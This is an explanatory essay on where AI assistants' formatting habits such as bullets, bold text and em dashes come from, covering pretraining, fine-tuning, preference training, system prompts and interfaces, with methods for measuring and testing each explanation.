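# Where AI assistants' formatting habits come from: explanations other than rater reward, and how to test them

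## Formatting habits and the ways a model can acquire them

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, often answer with headings, bulleted lists, bold phrases, tables or emojis that nobody requested, and some scatter em dashes through their prose. A formatting habit is a tendency to use a visible device like these when the user has not asked for it. People often explain such habits by saying that developers hired raters to compare answers, the raters preferred neatly laid-out ones, and training pushed the model towards those. That may well be right for some models, but an assistant goes through several other stages before it reaches the user. Most of them could produce the same habit, and a finished answer looks the same whichever stage was responsible.

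Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning language models into assistants, sets two answers to one question side by side. The question is how to sleep better. An early language model replies in a single sentence: keep a regular bedtime, avoid late caffeine, have a dark and quiet bedroom. The richer answer has a title, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day and a rule of thumb at the end. On the screen the user sees real headings and bullets, but the model itself produces only plain text with symbols in it, in a notation called Markdown. Condensed and reworded, the richer answer looks like this underneath:

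```
# Better sleep

**Tonight**

1. Dim the lights for the last hour.
2. Skip caffeine after lunch.

**Every day**

- Get up at the same time, weekends included.
- Get some morning light.
```

In Markdown, a hash sign marks a heading, double asterisks mark bold text and hyphens mark bullets. An app renders Markdown by turning these symbols into formatting. If it doesn't, the user sees the symbols themselves. Em dashes and emojis are ordinary characters, so they don't need rendering.

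### From raw text to a chat window

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that if it is given a question about the capital of France, it may carry on with questions about Germany and Italy. The model can acquire formatting habits at this stage because the training text contains a lot of formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) points out that programmers write their documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub in Markdown, and that the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public training set, draws on GitHub and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Freeburg acknowledges that nobody has published a good estimate of Markdown's share of training text.

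Pretraining text can also contain questions and answers, some written by other models. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) added millions of maths problems with machine-written solutions to the pretraining text of small models so that they could track each style of solution later. Many developers keep their pretraining data secret, so an outsider cannot rule out that a "base" model has already seen many assistant-style answers.

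Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the model usually learns only from the answer and not from the prompt:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration. Every token has equal weight in the sum, so an asterisk that opens a bold phrase counts as much as a word that states a fact. If seven in ten demonstrations for some type of question use bullets, a model that fits them well will use bullets about seven times in ten.

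The formatting a model learns from demonstrations therefore depends on who or what wrote them. Lambert puts the number of examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, at roughly 10,000, mostly written by people. Such writers usually follow annotation guidelines, which describe what a good answer looks like. He puts the number for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, at about a million, mostly generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Training one model (the student) on the outputs or token probabilities of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and the student learns the teacher's layout as well as its content.

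In preference training, a rater compares answers to the same prompt and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model that scores new answers, then train the assistant to get higher scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the assistant directly on the compared pairs. The rater judges the whole answer, so choosing it for its accuracy also counts in favour of any bullet points it contains. The rater may be a person or a model, and *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that people, GPT-4 and many reward models tended to favour lists and bold text.

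Lambert quotes responses from two Tülu 3 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Asked what RLHF is, the earlier SFT checkpoint replies in four paragraphs of prose. The later DPO checkpoint starts in prose, then switches to numbered points with bold labels, followed by lists of applications and challenges. A single example chosen for illustration doesn't show how often this change occurs.

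Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems with a checkable answer, usually in maths or code, and a program assigns the reward, for instance 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues found that this stage changes the style of the answers even though nobody rates them. One of their models, with 150 million parameters, began by writing 62% of its solutions in the style of one dataset and 28% in the style of another. Within the first pass over the problems, it had switched to the style that started at 28%. When the researchers doubled the amount of the majority dataset in pretraining, the model settled on that dataset's style instead, and its accuracy fell. In a further run, even the quotation marks around a descriptive note in the code became uniform, though they had no bearing on whether the answer was right.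 The result makes it plausible that an unrated stage can make a model settle on a layout it already uses. However, these models are tiny and the styles are ways of writing out a maths solution, mostly as code, so the result doesn't show where a commercial assistant's bullet points come from.

A correctness check does not reward tidiness either. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with such a check, without giving it demonstrations first. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the company's reasoning models, reports that R1-Zero wrote hard-to-read answers and switched between languages. For its successor, R1, the developers went back to demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, describes how they kept R1-Zero outputs that had a correct final answer and a readable format, and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rework them for "proper formatting".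 At least one source of R1's formatting is therefore documented, namely the combination of a data filter and a rewriting prompt.

The order of training stages varies, and by 2026 the stages no longer form a single sequence. Lambert describes recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one student. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each. A habit in the final model may have come from any of its teachers.

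The system prompt and the interface can also affect formatting after training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it can require or forbid formatting. The interface then renders the Markdown or displays it as raw text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a case that involves both. GPT-5 leaves Markdown out of its final answers by default in the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, because their apps may not render it. Developers can mostly restore Markdown by adding a few lines to the prompt. The effect can fade over a long conversation, so OpenAI suggests repeating the instruction every three to five user messages.

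### The rater-reward account and its rivals

The rater-reward account is the claim that a formatting habit exists because preference judgements favoured it and training then optimised for those judgements. Other explanations put the cause elsewhere:

- Pretraining text: the model saw a great deal of text with this layout before anyone trained it as an assistant, and it continues in the same manner.
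- Annotation guidelines: the writers of the demonstrations followed instructions that called for structure, and SFT taught the model to reproduce what they wrote.
- Imitation of earlier assistants: developers trained the model on another chatbot's answers, deliberately or because the web was full of them, and the formatting came too.
- System prompts: the model formats because hidden instructions tell it to, and would do so less without them.
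- Interfaces: developers whose apps render Markdown have a reason to train or instruct a model to write it, and developers whose apps do not render it have a reason to do the opposite.

RLVR has no separate entry because the layout it strengthens has to come from one of the other sources. It does fit poorly with the rater-reward account, since it involves no raters.

### Introducing, amplifying, keeping in place

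A training stage can introduce a habit that the model hardly ever showed before, amplify an existing habit by making it more frequent, or preserve one that would otherwise have faded in later training. "RLHF causes bullet points" could mean any of these, and evidence for one of them only weakly supports the others.

Amplification is the easiest to see. The Llama 3 model that Zhang and colleagues trained with DPO already favoured bold and lists, and the training increased its use of both. But they started from Meta's finished chat model, so raters at Meta may also have contributed to the earlier habit.

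Training can also preserve a habit the model already has, though this is less familiar. Developers commonly add a penalty to reinforcement learning that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. When Zhao and colleagues made this penalty ten times stronger in one run, some answers kept a style that had disappeared under the weaker penalty. The penalty alone preserved that style, since nothing in the reward favoured it.

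Claims that a training stage introduced a habit need the most care, because a rare habit is easy to miss in the stage before. If a base model uses a device in one answer out of a thousand, a tester who reads a hundred answers has about a 90% chance of seeing none, and may wrongly conclude that the next stage introduced it. Training can also reduce formatting. Freeburg counted 28 Markdown features in about 8,200 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and only 5 in about 9,200 words from the chat version. The samples are small, but they are evidence against the assumption that assistant training always adds formatting.

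### Immediate and remote causes

Suppose a company trains a new model on answers from an older chatbot, and the older chatbot uses bullets because raters liked them. The immediate cause of the new model's bullets is imitation, and the raters' preference is a remote cause. Both explanations are correct, but they suggest different fixes. Changing the company's own reward model might do little, since the new model did not get its bullets that way. Replacing or reformatting the copied answers would address the immediate cause.

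OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such chain, though for a verbal tic and not a formatting habit. The company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The reward used to train that personality scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The tic then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins in the SFT data for a later model, GPT-5.5. That model never shipped with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. An investigator who looked only at GPT-5.5's SFT data would have found a real cause but missed the earlier reward that contributed to it. Outsiders cannot check the data behind OpenAI's account of its own product,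 but the mechanism would work just as well for a formatting habit such as bold headings.

### Causes in the weights and causes at the time of use

Pretraining, SFT, preference training and RLVR all change the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. A system prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights. Rendering changes neither the weights nor the text, only what the user sees. OpenAI could not retrain GPT-5.5 in time to remove its habit of mentioning goblins, so it added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction. With the instruction in place, Codex users might reasonably have concluded that the model had no such habit.

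Developers who see only a model's output can't easily tell whether a formatting habit comes from training or from a hidden system message. On OpenAI's developer forum, for example, the user _j complained that OpenAI was adding a hidden system message to stop GPT-5 from writing Markdown. The claim is unverified, and training could have produced the same plain answers.

The distinction between prompted and trained habits is also blurry, because a prompt works only on a model trained to follow it. Weights can hold a conditional habit, such as using bullets in one setting and prose in another. A test without the system prompt measures the habit that remains when the condition is absent.

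### Why several explanations can hold at once

The explanations mostly concern different stages of one process, so evidence for one need not count against another. Freeburg argues, for example, that Markdown-heavy text made the em dash available to models and preference training then favored it. Freeburg also admits that this combined account is hard to refute, because it can explain a model that uses many em dashes by saying training amplified the tendency, and a model that uses none by saying training suppressed it.

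Asking how much each cause contributes makes the matter testable, and a little algebra shows what "how much" can mean. In RLHF with a drift penalty of strength β, suppose that a formatted answer earns Δr more reward than a plain one and that the two are otherwise alike. In the ideal case, where training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty,

odds of formatting after training = odds before × exp(Δr / β)

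The starting odds come from pretraining and SFT, and the multiplier comes from the raters. If the starting odds were exactly zero, no reward could raise them. With invented numbers and a multiplier of 20, the adoption rate (the share of answers that contain the device at least once) comes out as follows:

| Formatting before preference training | Raters indifferent | Raters favour formatting |
|---|---|---|
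| Rare | 0.1% | 2% |
| Common | 20% | 83% |

The model at 83% would fall to 20% without the raters' preference, a drop of 63 points, and to 2% without the common start, a drop of 81. Because these drops add up to 144 points, well over 83, the habit can't be divided into a fixed percentage due to raters and a remainder due to the earlier data. We can instead say how far the rate would move if one cause were absent and everything else stayed the same.

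An explanation of a formatting habit applies only to that habit in that model. When Freeburg told GPT-4.1 to write in prose without Markdown, its headings, bullets and bold text fell from 6.27 per thousand words to zero, but its em dashes fell only from 10.62 to 9.10. The bullets and em dashes in that model may have different causes.

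## Measuring a habit and writing down what each explanation predicts

The complaint "It uses too many lists" can mean that too many answers contain a list or that the answers contain too many list items. The adoption rate measures the first, since an answer with one bullet counts the same as an answer with forty. Density, the number of list items (or headings, bold phrases or em dashes) per 1,000 words, measures the second.

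Suppose that two models answer the same ten questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 300 | 800 |
| List items in all ten answers | 30 | 50 |
| Items per answer | 3 | 5 |
| Items per 1,000 words | 10 | 6.25 |

Model B produces more list items, but its density is lower because its answers are longer. Neither figure determines the adoption rate. Model A may have put three items in every answer, for an adoption rate of 100%, or all 30 in one answer, for 10%.

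The choice between density and adoption rate matters most when a tester compares checkpoints, because training can change the length of answers. If a training stage adds 500 words of prose to every answer and doesn't change the lists, density falls and the adoption rate stays the same. If it lengthens answers at constant density, the adoption rate tends to rise, since a longer answer has more room for at least one list. Density can also change with length. Freeburg got 11.5 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1 when asking for 1,000-word essays, and 14.0 when asking for 5,000 words. Testers should therefore report density, adoption rate and answer length.

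Czuma (2026) did this for human-submitted text in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, using the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a server for medical research that has not yet been peer reviewed. Czuma mainly measured whether a section contained any em dash, so that one author who used dozens could not distort the result. The share of sections with an em dash rose 2.7-fold after the release of ChatGPT, and the length-adjusted rate rose 3.3-fold.

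Both figures also depend on the mix of questions. If a model uses lists in 80% of how-to answers and 10% of opinion answers, its adoption rate is 45% on a test set split evenly between the two, but 66% if four in five questions are how-to questions. Testers therefore need to report the figures separately for each type of request. Freeburg's prompts all asked for essays, a genre in which people rarely use bullets. GPT-5.4 wrote those essays without any Markdown, but that doesn't show whether it would use Markdown to explain the steps for setting up a website.

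Some published formatting scores may be useful for judging quality, but they don't measure how often a model uses lists. *MDEval* (2025) has a strong model rewrite each answer in better Markdown and scores the original by how little the rewriter changed. A plain paragraph that suits its question can get a low score if the rewriter tends to add headings. *FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) computes a structure score by comparing summaries of the answer and a reference document.

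### Prompts that already ask for structure

Test prompts need screening for requests that already call for formatting. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 300 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. They reviewed the questions by hand and used GPT-5.4-Mini to remove instructions such as "write in bullet points".

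This removes explicit requests but not implicit ones. Their set still includes "What are the different types of shoes?" and "Give me creative nicknames", which most people would probably answer with a list. A tester can mark such questions in advance and report them separately. Including questions with no obvious parts, such as whether a particular job is a good one, also helps, because a bulleted answer to one of these is stronger evidence of a habit.

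### Turning symbols into counts

The simplest counter searches the text for Markdown symbols, but it can miscount answers that contain code. It would count a Python comment as a heading, for example, because both start with a hash sign. Qiu and colleagues instead used a parser, a program that reads Markdown as an app would before displaying it, and added a pattern search for bullets that the parser missed. They give densities per 100 words, which a reader has to multiply by ten to compare with Freeburg's.

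Parsers can misread badly formed Markdown, which models write quite often. A code block opens and closes with a fence, usually three backticks. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, asked nine models for Markdown documents with code examples, without mentioning whether to wrap the answer in a fence. The models wrapped 37% of the answers anyway. A parser treats everything inside a fence as code, so it misses the headings in a wrapped answer. If the document has code examples of its own, an inner fence can close the outer one too early, and the parser may then read Python comments left outside the fence as headings. Ordinary questions probably trigger this much less often than requests for Markdown documents, but a tester should still check a sample of answers in which the parser found nothing. Lee and Kang also dropped answers that hit the length limit, which is sensible here because such an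 answer may stop in the middle of a code block.

A tester measuring em dash use has to decide what counts as an em dash. Freeburg counted only the em dash character, and checked that Llama, which scored zero, was not using double hyphens or shorter dashes instead. Qiu and colleagues counted em dashes, double hyphens and spaced hyphens together, so their dash figures can't be compared with Freeburg's.

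The text can also lose its symbols before the tester sees it. Czuma first searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and found no em dashes because PubMed standardises punctuation. Answers copied from a chat window have the same problem because rendering has already removed the asterisks and hash signs, so the raw output from an API is safer to use.

Czuma then checked the counting program by hand on two samples of 200 papers. Czuma included extra papers with em dashes in one sample because, at the pre-ChatGPT rate, a random 200 would have contained only about eight such papers, too few to show whether the program was missing any.

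### Sampling settings and repeated answers

A model gives different answers to the same question because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so a 60% chance of starting a list becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. Lee and Kang used temperature zero, which suits a benchmark that others will want to rerun but exaggerates or hides moderate tendencies.

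Qiu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. This top-p setting restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which can hide a rare habit. If a heading marker has a 3% chance at the start of an answer and more probable tokens already cover 90%, the model will never begin with a heading. Someone looking for traces of a habit in an early checkpoint should leave top-p off.

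A tester who can collect only a fixed number of answers should ask more questions rather than repeat the same ones. Qiu and colleagues collected at least 30 usable answers per question from each model. When they compared two answers from the same model to the same question, only 7.2% of pairs had a list in one answer but not the other. For pairs drawn at random across questions and models, the figure was 36.8%. Most of the variation is therefore between questions or between models. If one model's answers to different questions differed about as often as the random pairs did, then 300 answers, 30 to each of ten questions, would give about as precise an estimate of how often it uses lists as 12 answers to 12 different questions.

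Uncertainty estimates also have to account for the similarity between answers to the same question. Qiu and colleagues used a bootstrap, in which they drew a new set of questions at random from the original set 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time. Because they resampled whole questions, they did not count 30 similar answers as 30 independent pieces of evidence. Freeburg's ten essay topics per condition are a small sample by this standard, even though they yielded about 10,000 words per model.

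### Intervals for rare devices

Many of the tests in this field turn on whether a device is absent or merely rare. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. If a tester sees no headings in 100 answers, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval claims certainty that the model never writes one. Lee and Kang used the Wilson interval, which avoids this:

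(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If none of 100 answers has headings, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. If none of 1,000 does, the upper end is about 0.4%. The formula assumes independent answers, so when each question is sampled several times, it's better to use the number of questions as n.

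Densities need similar care when they come from small counts. Freeburg's rate of 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B is based on four em dashes. A standard 95% interval for a count of four is 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words, and it would be wider if several of the four came from one essay.

### Human baselines

"Too many" also implies a comparison with people. Freeburg measured eight published essays and found between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words. Every model in Freeburg's main test stayed below the top of that range, so whether a model overuses the em dash depends heavily on which writers it is compared with. The human writing used as a baseline has to be in the same genre as the answers being tested.

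The human baseline also has to come from before chatbots were common. Czuma found an em dash in 4.23% of Discussion sections posted before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The increase didn't appear in acknowledgements or data-availability statements, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. Czuma does not claim to have shown that chatbots caused the rise. But a baseline drawn from 2025 papers would be nearly five times as high as the earlier one, possibly because it would include the chatbot habit being studied.

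Medical papers are a poor match for chat answers. Answers posted on a question-and-answer site before late 2022 would be closer, and would also provide a baseline for lists and headings, which Czuma and Freeburg do not. A baseline can show that a model's rate is unusual, but not which stage of training caused it.

### The table of predictions

To find the cause, a tester has to know in advance what each explanation predicts, because otherwise almost any result can be made to fit. Czuma's study is again a good model. Before computing any results, Czuma decided to call a rise of five percentage points or more substantial and a rise of less than two points trivial, regardless of statistical significance. Czuma also planned a placebo test, splitting the years before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date, and found a difference of only 0.13 points. A tester of formatting habits can similarly compare two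 batches of answers from the same checkpoint. Any difference between them is noise, and a real effect should be clearly larger.

Each column below assumes that a single cause produces the entire habit. "Rare" means no more common than in ordinary text of the same kind.

| Observation | Pretraining text | Annotation guidelines | Imitation of an assistant | Rater reward | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
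| The tester removes the system prompt | Habit stays | Habit stays | Habit stays | Habit stays | Habit goes |
| The base model answers the questions | Habit present | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| SFT checkpoint compared with base model | No rise | Rise | Rise | No rise | No rise |
| Final rate compared with the demonstrations | Can be higher | About equal | About equal | Higher | Higher only with the prompt |
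| Layout resembles one particular teacher | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Only the reward changes | No change | No change | No change | Habit changes | No change |

Interfaces have no column of their own because they affect the model through the system prompt, the annotation guidelines or the instructions to raters, and the model then behaves as predicted in the column for whichever of these was involved. Only the developer's documents, or a comparison of products with different interfaces, can show that the interface was the reason for the habit.

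**Removing the system prompt** distinguishes the system-prompt explanation from the four that involve training, but it doesn't distinguish those four from one another. Freeburg sent no system prompt, and ten of the twelve models still used some Markdown in their essays. A system prompt can't fully explain the Markdown from those ten, unless the provider adds hidden instructions.

**The base model's answers** help test whether the habit comes from pretraining text. If the base model already has the habit at full strength, no later stage needs to have introduced it. However, pretraining text may include chatbot answers, so this result may not show whether the model learned the habit from ordinary documents or by imitating chatbots. If the base model lacks the habit, guidelines, imitation, raters and system prompts all remain possible sources. Testers usually have to show a base model a few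 example answers before it will respond sensibly, and it may copy their layout. Qiu and colleagues therefore used one set of examples with formatting and one without. They discarded 24% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers as unusable when the examples were plain, but 9% when they were formatted, so the two sets of answers they compared had been filtered differently.

**A rise at SFT** points to guidelines or imitation rather than rater reward, because preference training has not yet happened. It doesn't distinguish guidelines from imitation, since both work through the demonstrations. It also doesn't entirely rule out pretraining text, because a few formatted demonstrations may be enough to bring out a layout the model had already learned. In the two training pipelines that Qiu and colleagues followed, many formatting differences emerged at SFT, and later stages altered them unevenly.

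If a model uses a format more often than its demonstrations do, that counts against plain copying, and therefore against guidelines and imitation. It favors causes that can amplify a habit: raters, a system prompt, a leftover tendency from pretraining, or RLVR, which can make one of a model's existing styles dominant without any raters. The result doesn't distinguish among these causes. The comparison has to use the same types of request for the model and the demonstrations, and a temperature above zero. At temperature zero, a model that has learned from its demonstrations to use bullets in 70% of answers may use them in every answer, which would look like amplification.

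**Resemblance to one teacher** can separate imitation from guidelines, which the SFT comparison cannot do. Layout is distinctive enough to make this test workable. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers replaced every word in each answer with a placeholder and kept only the Markdown elements. A classifier still identified the model that wrote the answer 73.1% of the time. For example, ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item, while Claude used simpler lists.

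Similar use of headings is stronger evidence of a link between two models than similar use of lists. Qiu and colleagues found that the difference between models in whether they use lists fell by about 40% between 2024 and 2026, so two recent models may use lists equally often without either having learned from the other. Two answers to the same question differed in whether they used headings in 40% of pairs from different models, against 8% of pairs from the same model. Imitation and a shared source, such as a public dataset that both developers used, would explain even a close match equally well.

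**Changing only the reward** separates the effect of rater reward from other causes. The tester trains two copies of the same SFT checkpoint with the same prompts and settings but different rewards. Finding no difference in formatting means little if the starting checkpoint almost never formats, because training has hardly any formatted answers to reward. A difference could arise because the reward favoured formatting itself or something that tends to come with it, such as length.

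Evidence that raters like formatting cannot replace this test. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from a French site where users compare two chatbot answers. A one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold went with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the model and other formatting. That is a win rate of about 54% in an otherwise even contest. A reward built from such votes could favour bold text, but the study does not show that any developer's reward did.

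The tester also has to record who or what did the rating. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content and preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. With so few pairs, this result is compatible with no preference. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with one of those models changes the reward, even if the written criteria stay the same.

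## System prompts and chat interfaces: testing the model without the product

The easiest way to look for the cause of a formatting habit is to test the model without the product and see whether the habit remains. A chat app combines a model with a system prompt, some tools and a screen that renders Markdown, and any of these might account for the bullets. A tester can use the API to put the same questions to the model alone, without access to its training data.

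### Three versions of the same request

The tester sends each question to the same model version under three conditions: with the product's full system prompt, with that prompt minus the sentences about formatting, and with no system prompt. The sampling settings and length limit stay the same. The second condition is needed because a long system prompt changes much more than layout. It may include an instruction to be brief, and a brief answer has less room for a list.

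The table gives some possible results, with invented adoption rates for lists:

| Full prompt | Formatting sentences removed | No prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The prompt has little effect on the habit |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | The formatting instructions produce most of the habit |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | Something else in the prompt produces most of it |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | The instructions hold back a habit the model has without them |

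In the third row, the "something else" could be a sample answer, an instruction about tools or the layout of the prompt itself. Developers often write long prompts in Markdown, and the model may continue in the same style. In *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant relied on this by writing part of a system prompt with headings and nested bullets and telling the model to follow that style. A tester can check for this effect by rewriting the prompt as plain paragraphs with the same content and running the questions again.

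Because every question appears in all three conditions, the tester should compare the answers question by question. Suppose 180 of 300 questions get a list under the full prompt and 150 get one after the tester removes the formatting sentences, a drop of 10 percentage points. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. But if 45 questions lost their list, 15 gained one and 240 stayed the same, the margin calculated from those changes is only about 5 points. Interleaving the three conditions on the same days also helps, in case the provider updates something partway through the test.

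Freeburg's essays cover only the condition without a system prompt, so they can't show how much a product's prompt would add or take away.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about formatting

To run the full-prompt condition, a tester needs the product's prompt. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, with dated revisions. According to its *System prompts* page, updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, so a tester who calls Claude through the API starts without them and can paste them in.

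Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Claude model lines that differ in capability and speed. Their published formatting rules have changed over about a year:

| Model and date of prompt | Lists | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, autumn 2025 | None in casual chat, reports or explanations unless the user asks | As little bold text and as few headings as clarity allows; almost no emojis |
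| Fable 5, June 2026 | Only if the user asks or the content makes them essential; none in reports or explanations unless the user asks | As little bold text and as few headings as clarity allows |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | If the user asks or they help with clarity | No rule on bold text or headings |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | If the user asks or they help with clarity | As little formatting as clarity allows; none in friendly or emotional chats |
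| Opus 5, 30 October 2026 | Same as in July | No asides between em dashes |

The 2025 rules come from an older copy of Anthropic's *System prompts*, and the Fable 5 rules come from the prompt Anthropic published for that model. The other rules come from two translated Anthropic pages that leave the prompts in English, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

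Most of these rules restrain formatting, with modest exceptions. Anthropic says it uses the system prompt to encourage code snippets in Markdown, and the 2025 prompts specify a standard form of Markdown for any bullets Claude writes. The published formatting rules contain no instruction to add headings or to turn a simple explanation into a list. The published prompt is therefore a poor explanation for unrequested bullets in an answer from Sonnet 4.5 in the app.

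The 2026 rules that allow lists are harder to interpret. "Use lists when they help with clarity" could lead a model that puts everything in bullets to use fewer lists, or a model that rarely uses lists to use more. A tester can't tell which from the wording alone and has to run the model with and without the rule.

### Is a rule against lists evidence of a habit?

*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which often suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. On this view, a prompt is partly a list of what the model did before its developers told it to stop. Anthropic would have had little reason to write four paragraphs about lists and bold text in Fable 5's prompt if Claude models seldom overused them, so those paragraphs are evidence that the habit comes from the model's weights.

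The evidence is weaker for any one model than for Claude models in general, because developers reuse prompts. The Fable 5 rules repeat much of the wording for Sonnet 4.5, including a sample sentence showing how to write a list as prose. Anthropic may have seen the habit in Fable 5, or seen it in an earlier model and kept the rule as a precaution.

The app's prompt doesn't affect API developers, so Anthropic's advice to them offers evidence about the model without the app. *Claude 4 best practices* explains how to steer Claude 4 models away from Markdown, and recommends asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of telling the model not to use Markdown. Developers would have less use for this advice if the models wrote plain prose by default. The page gives no rates, but it suggests that the habit exists without the app.

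If a model still uses bullets after being told not to use Markdown, the habit may be hard to override, or the model may respond badly to negative instructions. A tester should also try a positive wording before deciding which explanation is right.

When a developer drops a rule, the habit it targeted may remain. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed the ban on lists in reports and explanations. Training may have reduced the habit of using lists, or the newer model may follow instructions so closely that the old rule suppressed lists too much. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, the commentator Breunig (2026) raises the second possibility for a different rule. The older prompt recommended particular numbers of tool calls for easy and hard searches, and Breunig suggests that Claude may have been following those numbers too literally. The new prompt tells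 Claude to use as many calls as it needs.

OpenAI reports a clearer example from Cursor, a code editor. Cursor's prompt urged the model to be thorough when gathering information, which had worked well with older models. GPT-5 already tended to gather context, and on small tasks the same instruction often made it search repeatedly when it could have answered from memory. Cursor got better results by softening the wording. A formatting instruction's effect could also vary between models, so testers need to repeat the removal test for each new model.

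### When the bullets disappear but the list remains

Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig attributes this partly to a system prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. The Fable 5 prompt offers some support for this explanation, because in it Anthropic told the model to write lists inside sentences, in the form "some things include: x, y, and z".

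The explanation doesn't work as well for Opus 5. From its July 2026 prompt onwards, Anthropic allowed Opus 5 to use lists whenever they helped with clarity, and the published text contained no ban. If Opus 5 had the same clipped style, something else caused it, such as training or an unpublished instruction, and that may also have caused it in Fable 5. But Breunig gives no counts, so the resemblance is an impression. A tester could check it by running each model with the other's prompt and measuring sentence length, inline lists and bullets.

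This swap is also the way to compare models from the same company fairly. In August 2026, a user who found more bullets in Opus 5 than in Fable 5 in the app would have been comparing two prompts as well as two models, and so would someone comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1.

Opus 5 offers a cleaner comparison because Anthropic changed its prompt while keeping the model name. The prompt of 24 July has no rule about em dashes. The prompt of 30 October tells Claude to avoid mannered devices, starting with "asides set off by em-dashes", and the prompt of 9 November keeps the rule. If app users saw fewer em dashes in November than in August, the new rule could explain the whole drop without any retraining. A tester can check this by running the old and new prompts through the API on the same day. The October prompt also tells Claude to prefer short, direct sentences, so the tester should also run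 it with only the em-dash rule removed.

### Parts of a product that a tester can miss

Deleting every sentence about formatting does not remove every formatting cue from a prompt. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample answer to a parent who wants a birthday banner with a famous blue hedgehog. In it, the assistant refuses to draw the character and, after an em dash, offers an original one. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison describes sending the parent's request to Claude and getting a reply that repeated the sample almost word for word, including the em dash.

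Another sample shows Claude declining to copy a book cover and offering two alternatives in a numbered list. This conflicts slightly with a later rule that forbids bullet points in refusals. The prompts also contain many em dashes, even in the Opus 5 versions that tell Claude to avoid them. It is unclear whether these dashes affect Claude's punctuation, but a tester can replace them with commas and compare the responses.

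The published text is also incomplete. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending abusive conversations, although its published prompt no longer mentioned them. When asked, the model attributed them to separate blocks of instructions that the app adds for each active feature, such as web search, citations, memory and file creation. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, so this account needs confirmation. But instructions for citations or files could easily include layout rules. Anthropic also does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding tool, or Claude Cowork, its desktop app for office tasks.

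The app can add instructions after the conversation has begun. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that a reminder may appear at the end of the user's message to help it follow its instructions in a long conversation. Users can also set their own preferences for tone and formatting. A tester who pastes the published prompt into the API recreates only some of the instructions the model can receive in the app.

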